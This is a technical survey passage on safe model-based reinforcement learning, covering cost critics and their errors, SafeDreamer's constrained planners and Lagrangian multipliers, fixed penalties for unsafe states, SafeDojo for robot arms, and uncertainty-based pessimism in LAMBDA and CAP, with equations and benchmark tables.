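A planner that looks 15 steps ahead misses a hazard at step 40. The usual remedy is to roll the model forward 15 steps and use a critic to estimate the danger from there on. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) extends imagined rollouts in this way. The critic can substitute for a longer horizon only if it is accurate beyond the rollout and the policy it was trained on matches the policy that will act.

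#### Accuracy beyond the horizon

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, bound how much reward a planner can lose when both its model and its critic are imperfect:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γᴴ) × [ M + p/2 + γᴴ ε ]

Here ε is the critic's largest error, p is the shortfall from imperfect optimisation, and M is a model-error term. A longer horizon H reduces the weight of the critic's error inside the brackets but increases M. Planning improves on choosing actions from the critic alone when the critic is less accurate than the model.

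The theorem is about reward, but a predicted cost total has the same structure. It adds H predicted costs to γᴴ times the critic's value for the last state. With H = 15, γᴴ is 0.86 for γ = 0.99 and 0.96 for SafeDreamer's γ of 0.997, so a 15-step rollout keeps almost all of the critic's error. Halving the error's weight would take 69 steps with γ = 0.99 and 231 with γ = 0.997, and by then the model's predictions may be far from reality.

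An imperfect cost critic is often better than none. Sikchi and colleagues observe that planning without a critic is the same as planning with one that outputs zero everywhere, which for costs means assuming that nothing bad happens after the horizon. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that a short, reliable rollout of a world model doesn't show that a long-term safety condition holds. One version of SafeDreamer adds the cost critic to its planner to account for hazards beyond the horizon, although it also checks plans against summed costs to avoid critic errors. But a planner that uses a critic depends on it to estimate costs for most of the future.

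#### The policy behind the number

A safety critic estimates long-run danger under a particular policy. The 0.194 in the table is for a driver who may not brake. If a planner that would brake uses this critic, it will avoid states that it could handle safely. The opposite mismatch is more dangerous, because a critic for an agent that always brakes in time will rate states as safe where the actual driver crashes.

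Sikchi and colleagues call a related problem "actor divergence". In their system, a policy network supplies the actions for training the critic, while a planner chooses the actions in the environment. The planner visits different states than the policy network would, and errors can build up as the critic bootstraps. To address this, they keep the planner's choices close to the policy network's.

The same issue arises in SQRL's stored data. Early in training, a random policy may take a safe action and then a dangerous one, so a critic trained on all of this data would assign a high risk to the safe action. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic for a policy that rejects actions with too high an estimated risk. Thananjeyan and colleagues likewise train their critic for the combination of policies that chooses the actions, including the recovery policy.

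Srinivasan and colleagues prove that SQRL keeps the discounted probability of failure below its threshold while it learns a new task. The proof assumes that the critic is exactly right about every state and action in its experience, and that the training data cover everything the agent will meet. It also assumes that every safe state has an action leading to another safe state, which is not true of the tipping blocks. Srinivasan and colleagues say they make these assumptions for the analysis and not in their experiments. Because the proof assumes an accurate critic, the critic's accuracy still has to be tested.

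### How a critic inherits errors

When a critic is trained on imagined steps, its targets come from the cost head, the transition model and the critic's own estimates, because the true costs of those steps are unavailable. An error in any of the three can spread through the critic's estimates.

Small errors in the cost head add up. If the head outputs 0.01 too much in every state, the expected-cost critic is too high by 0.01/(1 − γ). That error is 3.3 at γ = 0.997 and 1 at γ = 0.99, where it equals the cost of a collision that is sure to happen on the current step. If the head misses a hazard, the critic learns a low expected cost for the hazard and for all the states that lead to it.

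The transition model adds errors of its own. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, split the gap between real and imagined cost exactly into two parts. In simplified notation, without discounting,

real cost − imagined cost = Σₜ E[ (cₜ − ĉₜ) + (V(real next state) − V(predicted next state)) ]

where V is the remaining cost that the model predicts, and the average runs over the states that the real system visits. The formula shows which transition errors matter. If the model gets the colour of a wall wrong, the remaining cost stays the same and the error contributes nothing. If it puts a robot five centimetres to the left, outside a hazard instead of inside, the error may be worth several steps of cost. The terms have signs, so a head that misses hazards and a model that drifts towards them can cancel out, and a correct total doesn't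 prove that either part is right. When a critic stands in for the end of the rollout, its own error comes on top.

#### Choosing the action with the luckiest error

Errors that average to zero still bias cost estimates downward when a policy chooses actions by their low predicted cost. Suppose five actions all have a true future cost of 1, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest of the five estimates averages about 0.42. A policy that minimises predicted cost picks the action with that estimate, and bootstrapping then passes the low estimate on to earlier states.

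Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) found this underestimation in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a standard Lagrangian agent that learns from stored experience, and compared its cost critic's predictions with the average discounted cost over 100 fresh test episodes. The predictions were far too low, and the agent broke its cost limit. They explain that such errors do more harm for costs than for rewards. A reward critic with large errors can still rank the actions correctly, but a Lagrangian method compares the predicted cost with a fixed limit, so even a small error can move its penalty weight in the wrong direction.

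A common technique from reward learning makes this worse. Many algorithms train two critics and use the lower value to avoid overestimating rewards. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents* does the same with its two cost critics, for the same reason, but the lower estimate of a cost is the less cautious one. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, instead train a critic to overestimate danger.

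#### Slow learning from one step at a time

With one-step targets, news of a failure moves back by a single step per update, and it passes through the critic's own inaccurate estimates on the way. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, measured how much this matters for a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. They trained critics to predict the worst future margin under a fixed walking policy, using recorded simulations and no world model. One critic used the discounted one-step rule. The other used the worst margin over a random number of recorded steps, 100 on average before they cut off the longest stretches, and bootstrapped only after that. The table gives the missed harms, here the share of states rated safe from which the robot later failed, out of all states that led to failure:

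| Task | One-step critic | Multi-step critic | Trained on full outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulated | 49.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Rough ground, simulated | 59.7% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Moving obstacles, simulated | 60.5% | 6.1% | 2.1% |
| Flat ground, real robot | 45.2% | 20.3% | 19.9% |
| Thrown balls, real robot | 72.2% | 30.5% | 23.2% |

An undiscounted one-step critic still missed 47.4% of the dangerous states in the first task, so discounting was not the main cause of the misses. All methods had 2,000 training updates, and the one-step critic might have improved with more. On the real robot, even the critic trained on full outcomes missed about a fifth of the dangerous states. In the real flat-ground test, where people pushed the robot, an average stretch of two steps worked slightly better than one of 100, missing 18.8%. Chen and colleagues suspect that noisy sensors make long-range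 predictions less dependable there.

Longer targets have another drawback in a world model, because the model has to predict the extra steps. Nakamura and colleagues stop their latent rollouts after 25 steps so they don't drift too far from the training data, and the critic must bootstrap for anything beyond that. Lengthening the rollouts can therefore reduce bootstrapping error, but only by adding transition error.

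#### Agreement with itself

A critic's value for a state can match its bootstrapped target even when the critic is wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026) give an example in *When World Models Lie*. They trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as before. One of the safety systems they tested becomes more cautious when the critic's value is higher than its target. After the car entered the zone, this difference stayed at zero for several steps, because the targets came from the same mistaken model as the critic. The system therefore did not adjust its threshold, and the car hit the obstacle.

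## Planning and training a policy under a predicted cost limit

An agent can act on its cost predictions in several ways. It can reject every plan whose predicted cost exceeds the limit and choose among the rest by reward. It can instead subtract the predicted cost from the predicted reward, after multiplying the cost by a weight that an algorithm keeps adjusting. It can also treat any unsafe state as final and give it a fixed penalty too large for any reward to offset. SafeDreamer uses the first two methods, alone and in combination.

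### Rejecting plans over the limit

SafeDreamer's basic planner is called OSRP, for online safety-reward planning. It uses the constrained cross-entropy method, a search procedure that Wen and Topcu published in 2018. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the planner goes through these steps for every decision:

1. Draw 500 sequences of 15 actions from a normal distribution, which has its own mean and spread for each action in the sequence. In tasks with sensor readings, add 25 sequences from a policy trained on reward alone.
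2. Roll each sequence forward in the world model from the current latent state, predicting a reward and a cost at every step.
3. Add up the predicted costs of each rollout, divide by 15 and multiply by the length of an episode.
4. Keep the sequences whose scaled cost is below the limit.
5. Rank these by predicted reward, including a critic's estimate of the reward after the last step, and select the best few.
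6. Compute the mean and spread of the selected sequences, and use them as the sampling distribution for the next round.

After six rounds, the planner draws one sequence from the final distribution and the robot carries out its first action.

If the predicted costs of a 15-step rollout add up to 0.06, the average is 0.004 per step, or 4 over an episode of 1,000 steps, so a planner with a limit of 2 per episode rejects the plan. To pass, the sum must stay below 0.03. A single step with a 3% predicted chance of contact reaches that threshold, even if the other 14 steps have a predicted cost of zero.

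The scaling assumes that cost will accrue throughout the episode at the same rate as in the next 15 steps, which makes the planner stricter than the constrained problem requires. A robot could cut through a hazard once on the way to a distant goal and stay within a limit of 25. The planner would reject that route, because a single step that is certain to be inside a hazard scales up to a cost of 67.

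If fewer plans than a preset minimum stay within the predicted cost limit, the planner ignores both the limit and the reward, and ranks all the plans by lowest predicted cost. A robot surrounded by hazards then looks for the least harmful way out. This is sensible, but it means the planner always returns an action, even when every plan it has found breaks the limit.

Refitting can also produce an unsafe plan. If half of the selected plans pass a hazard on the left and half on the right, their mean goes straight through it. The next round would reject plans close to that mean, but after the sixth round the robot's action comes from a newly sampled plan that is not checked.

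#### Choosing the limit

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) tested how much the choice of limit matters in this kind of planner. Its agent, SPOWL, plans only three steps ahead. When the limit applied to the predicted costs of those three steps alone, even a limit of 1 allowed about 70 unsafe steps in a 200-step episode. Only very small limits kept the agent safe, and these greatly reduced its reward.

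They then added a safety critic's estimate of later costs and tried limits from 1 to 25. Low limits stopped the agent from learning, while higher ones led to a steep rise in violations. Early in training the policy is unsafe, so the critic predicts high costs for almost any plan. The reward began to rise only after these predictions fell below the limit.

SPOWL therefore uses a moving threshold. It simulates several rollouts of its current policy, averages their predicted rewards and costs, and keeps only plans with at least the average reward and at most the average cost. It then takes a plan's first action only if the critics' estimates of its reward and safety are at least as good as those for the policy's action. More than 60% of its actions came from plans. The moving threshold avoids the early standstill, but it is loose when the policy is unsafe, so SPOWL's safety also depends on training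 the policy under a cost constraint.

### Adjusting the multiplier

OSRP ranks plans below the cost limit by predicted reward alone. With a limit of 2, it would choose a plan with a reward of 5 and a cost of 1.9 over one with a reward of 4.9 and no cost. A second version, OSRP-Lag, rejects plans in the same way but ranks the remaining ones by predicted reward minus λ times predicted cost. At λ = 0.1, the first plan scores 4.81 and the second 4.9, so OSRP-Lag would choose the safer plan. The cost in this ranking includes the safety critic's estimate of costs beyond step 15.

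OSRP-Lag sets λ with a PID controller, a standard device for holding a quantity near a target. It uses the real cost J of each training episode and the limit b:

λ = max(0, 0.1 (J − b) + 0.01 I + 0.01 D)

D is the rise in cost since the previous episode, or zero if the cost fell. I is a running total. In an ordinary PID controller, it would sum past excesses over the limit, so λ would keep growing while a violation persists. The published algorithm sums the rises D instead, which may be a misprint. Huang and colleagues also cap λ at 0.1, and an episode that exceeds the limit by one unit of cost is enough to reach the cap, so λ works almost like an on/off switch.

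The third version, BSRP-Lag, trains a policy in imagination with a method called the augmented Lagrangian. Let Δ be the predicted cost minus the limit. As long as λ + μΔ is at least zero, the policy's penalty and the new multiplier are

penalty = λΔ + (μ/2) Δ²  and  λ_new = λ + μΔ.

If λ + μΔ is negative, the multiplier λ becomes zero and the penalty no longer depends on the cost. The weight μ is at least 1 and never falls. With μ = 1, λ = 0.01, a limit of 2 and a predicted cost of 5, Δ is 3, the penalty is 4.53, and λ rises to 3.01. If the predicted cost then drops to 1, λ falls only to 2.01, so the penalty keeps pushing the policy to lower its cost for a while after it has met the limit.

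#### Real or predicted costs?

OSRP-Lag updates the multiplier λ from the costs the robot incurred, while BSRP-Lag updates it from predicted costs. If the cost head misses hazards, collisions still raise λ in OSRP-Lag, but λ can fall in BSRP-Lag even while the robot keeps colliding with them.

Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*. Their agent, Safe SLAC, learns a latent-state model with a cost head that predicts the probability of a violation. Unlike SafeDreamer, it uses no imagined rollouts and trains its safety critic and policy on latent states inferred from recorded experience. When they set the multiplier from the critic's predictions, the errors were large enough to keep the agent from learning safe policies, and standard corrections did not help. They therefore set the multiplier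 from the real cost of each training episode instead.

With that change, Safe SLAC met a cost limit of 25 in six camera tasks from Safety Gym, with three runs per task, except with the four-legged Doggo robot, whose cost was slightly above the limit. Tripling the multiplier's learning rate made Doggo much safer but reduced its reward. The designer therefore still had to tune how fast the penalty weight changed, even though the algorithm now set the weight itself.

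BSRP-Lag nevertheless reached very low costs with a multiplier based on predictions, so the approach can work. Its estimates come from 15-step rollouts of a stronger world model, while Safe SLAC's critic bootstraps after every step. This may explain their different results, though no experiment has isolated its effect.

### What SafeDreamer achieved

Huang and colleagues tested their agents on five camera tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with five runs per task and 2 million training steps. They mainly compared them with LAMBDA, an earlier agent by As and colleagues that also trains a policy in imagination under a cost constraint. BSRP-Lag earned a similar reward with 94.3% less cost. In the first Goal and Push tasks, SafeDreamer matched the reward of DreamerV3, which ignores costs, while keeping its cost near zero.

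Differences other than SafeDreamer's safety method may also have contributed to the 94.3%. LAMBDA uses the world model of the first Dreamer, which is two versions older than SafeDreamer's. Huang and colleagues also ran LAMBDA and Safe SLAC with a cost limit of 2, although both were designed and tested with a limit of 25.

The best version depended on the task:

- In the Button task, where obstacles move, OSRP earned more than BSRP-Lag. Huang and colleagues suggest that planning at every step helped the robot respond to the obstacles' movements.
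- In the Push task, the best strategy is for the robot to wedge its front into a gap in the box and push quickly. BSRP-Lag learned this trick, but both planners had difficulty finding it, perhaps because they examined too few plans that were too short.
- In the second Goal task, which has more hazards, OSRP-Lag was more cautious than OSRP.

Lowering the cost reduced the reward more in some tasks than in others. In a racing game where the cost counts skids, BSRP-Lag had an episode cost of 0.04, compared with 580 for DreamerV3, and its reward was only 1.5% lower. On a racetrack with barriers, it reduced the cost from 56 to 0.4, but its reward was 21% lower.

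#### Does a better cost head make the agent safer?

Huang and colleagues ran several ablations, changing one part of SafeDreamer at a time, and the results suggest that prediction quality matters. When they removed the image reconstruction loss in the first Goal task, the reward rose more slowly and the cost did not fall. In the second Goal task, a larger random code in the latent state reduced the cost more. Giving unsafe steps more weight in the cost head's loss also seemed to help, although the best weight may differ between tasks.

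Huang and colleagues infer that more accurate cost predictions made the agent safer. This is plausible, but they did not report any measure of the cost head's accuracy, such as its missed-harm rate or false-alarm rate. Episode cost cannot replace these measures because it could be near zero even with an inaccurate head. A head with many false alarms could keep the robot far from everything, and a head that misses some hazards could add little cost if the policy rarely goes near them.

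### Later tests of SafeDreamer

In 2025, two groups reran SafeDreamer as a baseline for their own agents. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which shares one author with SafeDreamer, used five camera tasks, with three runs per task and 4 million steps. During training, its agent receives extra information, such as the simulator's true state, which the cost head uses to make better predictions. Once trained, the agent acts from camera images alone.

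PIGDreamer kept its cost near zero and earned considerably more reward than SafeDreamer. LAMBDA matched PIGDreamer's reward but did not meet the cost limit, and it learned no useful policy for the Button task. These results suggest SafeDreamer gave up some reward for safety, which the original comparison with LAMBDA had not shown.

In one ablation, Huang, Wang and colleagues gave the extra information only to the critics and the heads, including the cost head, and this improved the agent only marginally. Most of the gain came from also training the camera-based latent state to resemble one computed with the extra information. Better cost predictions during training evidently help little if the policy cannot detect the same dangers from its own latent state.

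Latyshev and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on sensor readings instead of images, with 5 million steps. Their table also includes TD-MPC2, the agent on which they based SPOWL, which ignores costs. Each entry gives episode reward and then episode cost:

| Task | SafeDreamer | SPOWL | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal 1 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 27.5 / 52.3 |
| Point, Goal 2 | 5.2 / 0 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 27.4 / 179.0 |
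| Point, Push 1 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 18.7 / 1.8 | 20.8 / 34.2 |
| Point, Button 1 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 10.0 / 5.4 | 33.4 / 103.3 |
| Car, Goal 1 | 6.6 / 0 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 34.8 / 51.2 |
| Doggo, Goal 1 | 1.1 / 0 | 19.0 / 0.3 | 27.9 / 72.6 |
| Ant, Goal 1 | 0.2 / 0 | 38.9 / 2.0 | 61.0 / 70.9 |

SafeDreamer had a cost of zero in four tasks, but in each of them it earned less than 40% of SPOWL's reward. In the Doggo and Ant tasks it earned almost no reward. The Ant result is weak evidence about its safety method, because SafeDreamer requires episodes of more than 16 steps and Ant episodes can end sooner.

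These results are much worse than the original ones. Huang and colleagues reported that SafeDreamer beat its competitors on sensor readings in two of the same tasks, Goal 1 with Point and Goal 1 with Car. They changed the format of the readings to make them easier to model and bypassed the cost head, so the two setups may differ. Researchers also tend to tune their own agent more carefully than a baseline, which could have biased either comparison.

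The two groups also disagree about reconstruction. Latyshev and colleagues found that training SPOWL to reconstruct its inputs did not make it safer and considerably reduced its reward. The groups' results may differ because of the type of input. Without a reconstruction loss, an encoder may discard a distant hazard from a camera image, but a list of distances to nearby objects contains much less that it could discard.

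### A fixed penalty for unsafe states

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) shows that, under certain assumptions, a designer can calculate beforehand a penalty C large enough that the best policy avoids unsafe states. The designer first specifies which states are unsafe. In the modified problem, an agent that enters one of them stays there forever and receives a reward of −C at every step.

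Rewards elsewhere lie between r_min and r_max. Some states, such as the one with the tipping blocks, are not yet unsafe but lead to failure whatever the agent does. Thomas and colleagues assume that this failure follows within H steps and that transitions are deterministic, so each action in a given state has one outcome.

At best, an action that leads to certain failure earns r_max for H steps and −C from then on. Its value is therefore at most

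[ r_max (1 − γᴴ) − C γᴴ ] / (1 − γ).

A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can stay safe for ever. Even if it earns only the lowest reward at every step, its value is at least r_min / (1 − γ). The safe action is always better if the first value is below the second:

r_max (1 − γᴴ) − C γᴴ < r_min

Solving for C gives the bound:

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty C must exceed 0.11 if failure follows within 10 steps. This small penalty is enough because the agent receives it at every step after failure, forever, which cancels out the discounted reward of at most 9.6 that it can collect before failing. Later penalties are discounted more, so C must exceed 1.7 if failure can take 100 steps and 151 if it can take 500.

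The bound partly addresses Ray and colleagues' objection that a designer cannot calculate the right penalty weight in advance. It applies only when no violations are allowed, so it does not help a designer who can accept 25 unsafe steps per episode.

#### Where the guarantee stops

This method uses the engineer's definition of unsafe states in place of a cost head. If a designer used a learned failure classifier instead, the proof would cover only the states that the classifier labels unsafe, and the agent would receive no penalty for harms the classifier missed.

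The bound also assumes that the agent knows the true dynamics. A second theorem covers learned models that predict a set of possible next states. If the set always includes the true next state and the agent assumes the worst state in the set will occur, the agent will choose a safe action wherever some action still has a high enough value. SMBPO, the algorithm that Thomas and colleagues tested, instead averages over the models in an ensemble. The theorem does not cover averaging, but they found that it worked better, probably because assuming the worst made exploration too cautious.

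Choosing the penalty C is harder still when outcomes are random. If every action carries some risk, a larger C lowers the value of acceptable actions as well as dangerous ones. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension in which the designer tolerates a failure probability below p, and any riskier action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula for C divides by qγᴴ − p, so it works only if q is larger than p. But they also state that q can be at most p. If so, and if rewards are never negative, no penalty is large enough.

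SMBPO still did well in experiments. Thomas and colleagues tested it on four simulated robots. Three had to move forward without falling, and the fourth had to do so without hitting its head on the ground. Over five runs each, SMBPO matched or exceeded the rewards of several model-free safe algorithms, including SQRL and Recovery RL, with a fraction of their violations during training. Without the penalty, it learned about as quickly but had more violations. A larger C reduced violations further but slowed learning. In theory any C above the bound makes the best policy safe, but the designer still has to trade off safety against speed of learning.

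A penalty can also change during training. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) starts from a cautious penalty that provably guarantees safety, then adjusts it using feedback from the environment.

### Cost limits for instruction-following robots

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies an adjustable multiplier to a much larger kind of policy, a vision-language-action model. This network takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and outputs movements for a robot arm. The policy has 7 billion parameters, the world model, which generates video predicting the results of the arm's actions, has 14 billion, and the network that predicts danger has 1 million.

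This safety head takes the current latent state and the next eight proposed actions, and predicts the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. It doesn't use predicted future states. On one task, a version that used only predicted future states completed 36% of attempts without a collision, compared with 48% for the standard version. Using both kinds of input raised this to 50% but slightly lowered the overall completion rate, probably because errors in the generated video made the predictions noisier.

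Training takes place entirely in imagination. From each starting point, the policy generates 16 rollouts. A separate classifier scores their progress on the task, and the cost of a rollout is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. The algorithm rescales rewards and costs within each group of rollouts to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then reinforces rollouts with a high reward minus η times cost. After each group it updates the multiplier η:

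η_new = max(0, η + 0.05 × (average cost − 0.2))

A rollout with three steps where contact is certain and no other risk still meets the limit of 0.2, because its cost is 3/16, or about 0.19.

#### Results in simulation and on a real arm

The main measure is the safe-success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task without touching the obstacle. The benchmark, SafeLIBERO, has 16 simulated tasks at each of two levels. Level I places the obstacle close to the target object, and Level II places it further away but in the arm's path. All methods trained on Level I only. For the real arm, *SafeDojo* used five tasks with ten attempts each. The table gives task success and then safe success, in per cent:

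| Method | Level I | Level II | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDojo | 64.5 / 53.3 | 57.0 / 49.6 | 76 / 70 |
| SafeVLA (cost constraint, no world model) | 54.3 / 45.0 | 56.5 / 49.5 | 40 / 36 |
| WoVR (world model, no cost constraint) | 50.6 / 37.6 | 50.1 / 44.0 | 66 / 22 |

SafeDojo has a clear lead at Level I and almost none at Level II. The most striking results are on the real arm, where WoVR completed 33 of 50 attempts but touched the obstacle in 22 of those, while SafeDojo completed 38 and touched it in 3. However, ten attempts per task is few, and SafeDojo trained a separate policy for each task, whereas WoVR trained one for each group of four simulated tasks.

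SafeDojo also needed relatively little unsafe data. For each group of four tasks, its world model and safety head learned from 750 simulated collisions and 750 collision-free recordings. The demonstrations from the real robot were all collision-free. By comparison, training one of the SafeVLA policies involved 4,282 unsafe episodes.

#### The multiplier's starting value

In SafeDojo, using an adjustable multiplier, η, only partly removed the need to choose a penalty weight, because training consists of just 20 to 100 updates and η changes slowly. At an average cost of 0.1, η falls by 0.005 per update, so it takes about 40 updates to fall from 0.2 to zero. The starting value therefore made a large difference. On one task, safe success was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. In a separate test on that task, a fixed multiplier did almost as well as an adjustable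 one, with 46% safe success against 48%, while removing the safety head reduced safe success to 38%.

#### How well the safety head predicts contact

Unlike Huang and colleagues, *SafeDojo* reports a direct test of its danger predictions. On imagined rollouts from held-out data, the safety head had an ROC-AUC between 91% and 97%, depending on the group of tasks. This is the probability that the head scores a randomly chosen contact step above a randomly chosen safe one. The head therefore ranks steps well, but ROC-AUC does not measure the share of contacts missed at a given threshold, or whether a predicted probability of 10% means contact one time in ten. This calibration matters here because the multiplier depends on the size of the predictions.

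On the task used for the multiplier tests, the final policy had an average predicted cost of 0.10, half the limit, but in the simulator it still touched the obstacle in 28% of attempts. The two figures measure different things, since brief contact adds little to the predicted cost, but overly optimistic predictions may also have contributed to the gap. *SafeDojo* cautions that meeting the limit on predicted cost does not establish that the robot meets the original constraint once deployed.

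## Pessimistic cost estimates from model uncertainty

Pessimistic methods account for possible errors in the world model used to predict cost. They estimate how uncertain the model is and require the policy to stay within the cost limit even if the model's errors are unfavourable.

### Randomness and lack of data

A robot that brakes on a dusty floor slides a slightly different distance each time. This randomness is called aleatoric uncertainty. If the robot has seldom braked there, it also has too little data to estimate the average distance reliably, and this lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty. More data improves the estimate of the average but doesn't make the individual distances vary any less.

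Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, separate the two with an ensemble of networks, each of which predicts a mean next state and a variance. The variances estimate the noise, and the spread of the means reflects the lack of data. Their score for how far to trust a prediction is

noise variance / (noise variance + variance of the means).

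Suppose three networks all predict noise with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, but their mean predictions for the slide are 6, 10 and 14 centimetres. The noise variance is 4, the variance of the means is 10.7, and the score is 0.27. If more data brings the means to 9.5, 10 and 10.5, the score rises to 0.96, while the noise variance stays at 4.

A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a mean and a variance for every input, has an exact formula for how its uncertainty shrinks with repeated trials. Let k be its initial variance for the average outcome of an action, and σ² the variance of the noise in each outcome. After the robot has tried the action n times in the same state, the variance for the average outcome is kσ²/(σ² + nk). If k and σ² are both 1, this variance falls to about 0.09 after ten tries and 0.01 after a hundred, while the noise variance stays at 1.

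A limit on expected cost already averages over the noise, since good and bad luck tend to cancel out over many episodes. Epistemic uncertainty warrants more caution because a mistake about the average slide is the same in every episode, so more episodes don't average it out.

### The argument for pessimism

Let P be the set of models that are plausible given the data, p* the true dynamics, and Jᶜ(π, p) the expected cost of policy π under model p. If p* is in P, and the policy meets the limit b under the worst model in P, then

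Jᶜ(π, p*) ≤ max over p in P of Jᶜ(π, p) ≤ b.

The policy is therefore safe in reality, at least on average, if the set of models contains the true one, the cost predictor is correct and the agent can find the worst model in the set. Practical agents don't fully meet any of these conditions.

**Does the set contain the truth?** As, Krause and Sukhija (2024), in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, concede that this is hard to verify in many real settings. Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. For Gaussian processes, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the number of random models, M, that an agent must draw so that at least one is probably close to the truth:

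M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−d(B²/2 + φ)))

Here δ is the accepted chance of failure, d is the number of state variables, and B limits how far the true dynamics can depart from the initial guess. φ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. With invented values of δ = 0.05, B = 2 and φ = 3, two state variables require about 66,000 models and four require 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues describe the bound as conservative and worst-case. Their experiments used 30 models with Gaussian processes and 5 with neural networks. These ensembles worked well but were far too small for such a bound to cover.

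The inequality uses the true cost of each state, and the theory in *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the agent knows the cost function. A learned cost head might give a hazardous state a cost of zero even when every sampled model correctly predicts that the robot will enter it. The predicted cost would then be low under every model, so the agent would have no reason for caution.

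P usually contains infinitely many plausible models, and Vignola and colleagues note that an exact search for the worst one is generally intractable. Earlier agents used shortcuts and lost their guarantees. The simplest shortcut is to sample a few models and take the highest predicted cost among them, which can underestimate the highest cost in P but never overestimate it. If a tenth of the plausible models would put a policy over the limit, five independent samples have a 59% chance of missing all of them.

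### LAMBDA

LAMBDA, a 2022 agent by As and colleagues, trains one world model instead of several to save memory. Using a technique called SWAG, it records how the model's weights change during training, fits a normal distribution to them, and samples new sets of weights from that distribution to get slightly different world models.

Every training update then goes through these steps:

1. Take 32 stored sequences of 50 steps, update the world model on them, and infer the latent state at every step.
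2. Draw five sets of world-model weights.
3. From each latent state, imagine 15 steps under each of the five models, using the same policy.
4. Estimate the reward and the cost under each model, with critics supplying the part beyond the rollout.
5. Keep the highest of the five reward estimates and the highest of the five cost estimates.
6. Use these to update the critics, the policy and the multiplier.

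LAMBDA does this 100 times per episode, which adds up to 12 million imagined steps.

The optimistic reward estimate encourages the agent to try behaviour that might earn high reward, while the pessimistic cost estimate discourages behaviour that might be unsafe. The two estimates can come from different models, so the policy may train on a combination of reward and cost that no single model predicts.

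LAMBDA trains the policy to minimise the penalty minus the reward estimate. The penalty is BSRP-Lag's augmented Lagrangian, except that Δ is the pessimistic cost minus the limit. Its slope with respect to Δ is λ + μΔ, so the penalty rises faster the further the pessimistic cost exceeds the limit. Because the world model is differentiable, LAMBDA can backpropagate this gradient through the imagined states to the policy's weights.

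#### Five models on both sides of the limit

Suppose the limit is 25 and the five models predict costs of 14, 19, 22, 27 and 33 for the current policy. Let λ be 0.1 and μ be 0.01.

| | Average of the five | Worst of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 23 | 33 |
| Excess over the limit, Δ | −2 | 8 |
| New multiplier, λ + μΔ | 0.08 | 0.18 |

An agent that averages the cost estimates would accept this policy and relax its penalty. LAMBDA would treat the policy as unsafe and nearly double the multiplier. LAMBDA's caution is justified if the true cost is 27, but if it is 14, the robot gives up reward unnecessarily.

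With more data, the same policy can pass. If the predictions narrow to 22, 22.5, 23, 23.5 and 24, the average is still 23, but the highest is now 24, which is within the limit.

#### What LAMBDA achieved

Yarden As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six Safety Gym tasks, using camera images as input. They ran each task five times with a cost limit of 25, training for 1 or 2 million steps depending on the task.

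| Task | Reward | Cost per episode | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal 1 | 18.8 | 11.2 | 0.034 |
| Point, Goal 2 | 13.3 | 9.1 | 0.043 |
| Car, Goal 1 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 0.036 |
| Point, Push 1 | 0.3 | 21.4 | 0.017 |
| Point, Button 1 | 5.4 | 21.7 | 0.038 |
| Doggo, Goal 1 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 0.046 |

LAMBDA's final policies met the cost limit in all six tasks. None of the three model-free algorithms in the comparison did, even with 10 million steps or more. During training, however, LAMBDA exceeded the corresponding cost rate of 0.025 in five of the tasks.

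The average reward makes LAMBDA look better than it was on most tasks. With reward measured as a multiple of ordinary PPO's, LAMBDA averaged 1.53 and CPO, a constrained model-free algorithm, averaged 0.70. Most of LAMBDA's average comes from the Doggo task, where it scored 5.4. Without that task, LAMBDA averages 0.75 and CPO 0.98, although CPO exceeded the cost limit on every task.

LAMBDA failed to learn the Push task because the box hid the goal from the camera. When As and colleagues made the box partly transparent, LAMBDA solved the task safely.

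They also tested a version that averaged over the five models. It was less safe, generally earned less reward, and failed the Button task. This supports the overall design, but the change removed both the optimism about reward and the pessimism about cost, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. Another version replaced the policy with a planner that rejected unsafe plans and had no critic. It did much worse, apparently because it couldn't find goals that were out of view, whereas LAMBDA's policy had learned to turn around until it saw one.

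### CAP: a penalty that adapts

An agent can also use a single world model and add a charge for uncertainty to every predicted cost. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* introduced a method of this kind, CAP, and proved that

true cost ≤ E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( cₜ + γβ u(sₜ, aₜ) ) ],

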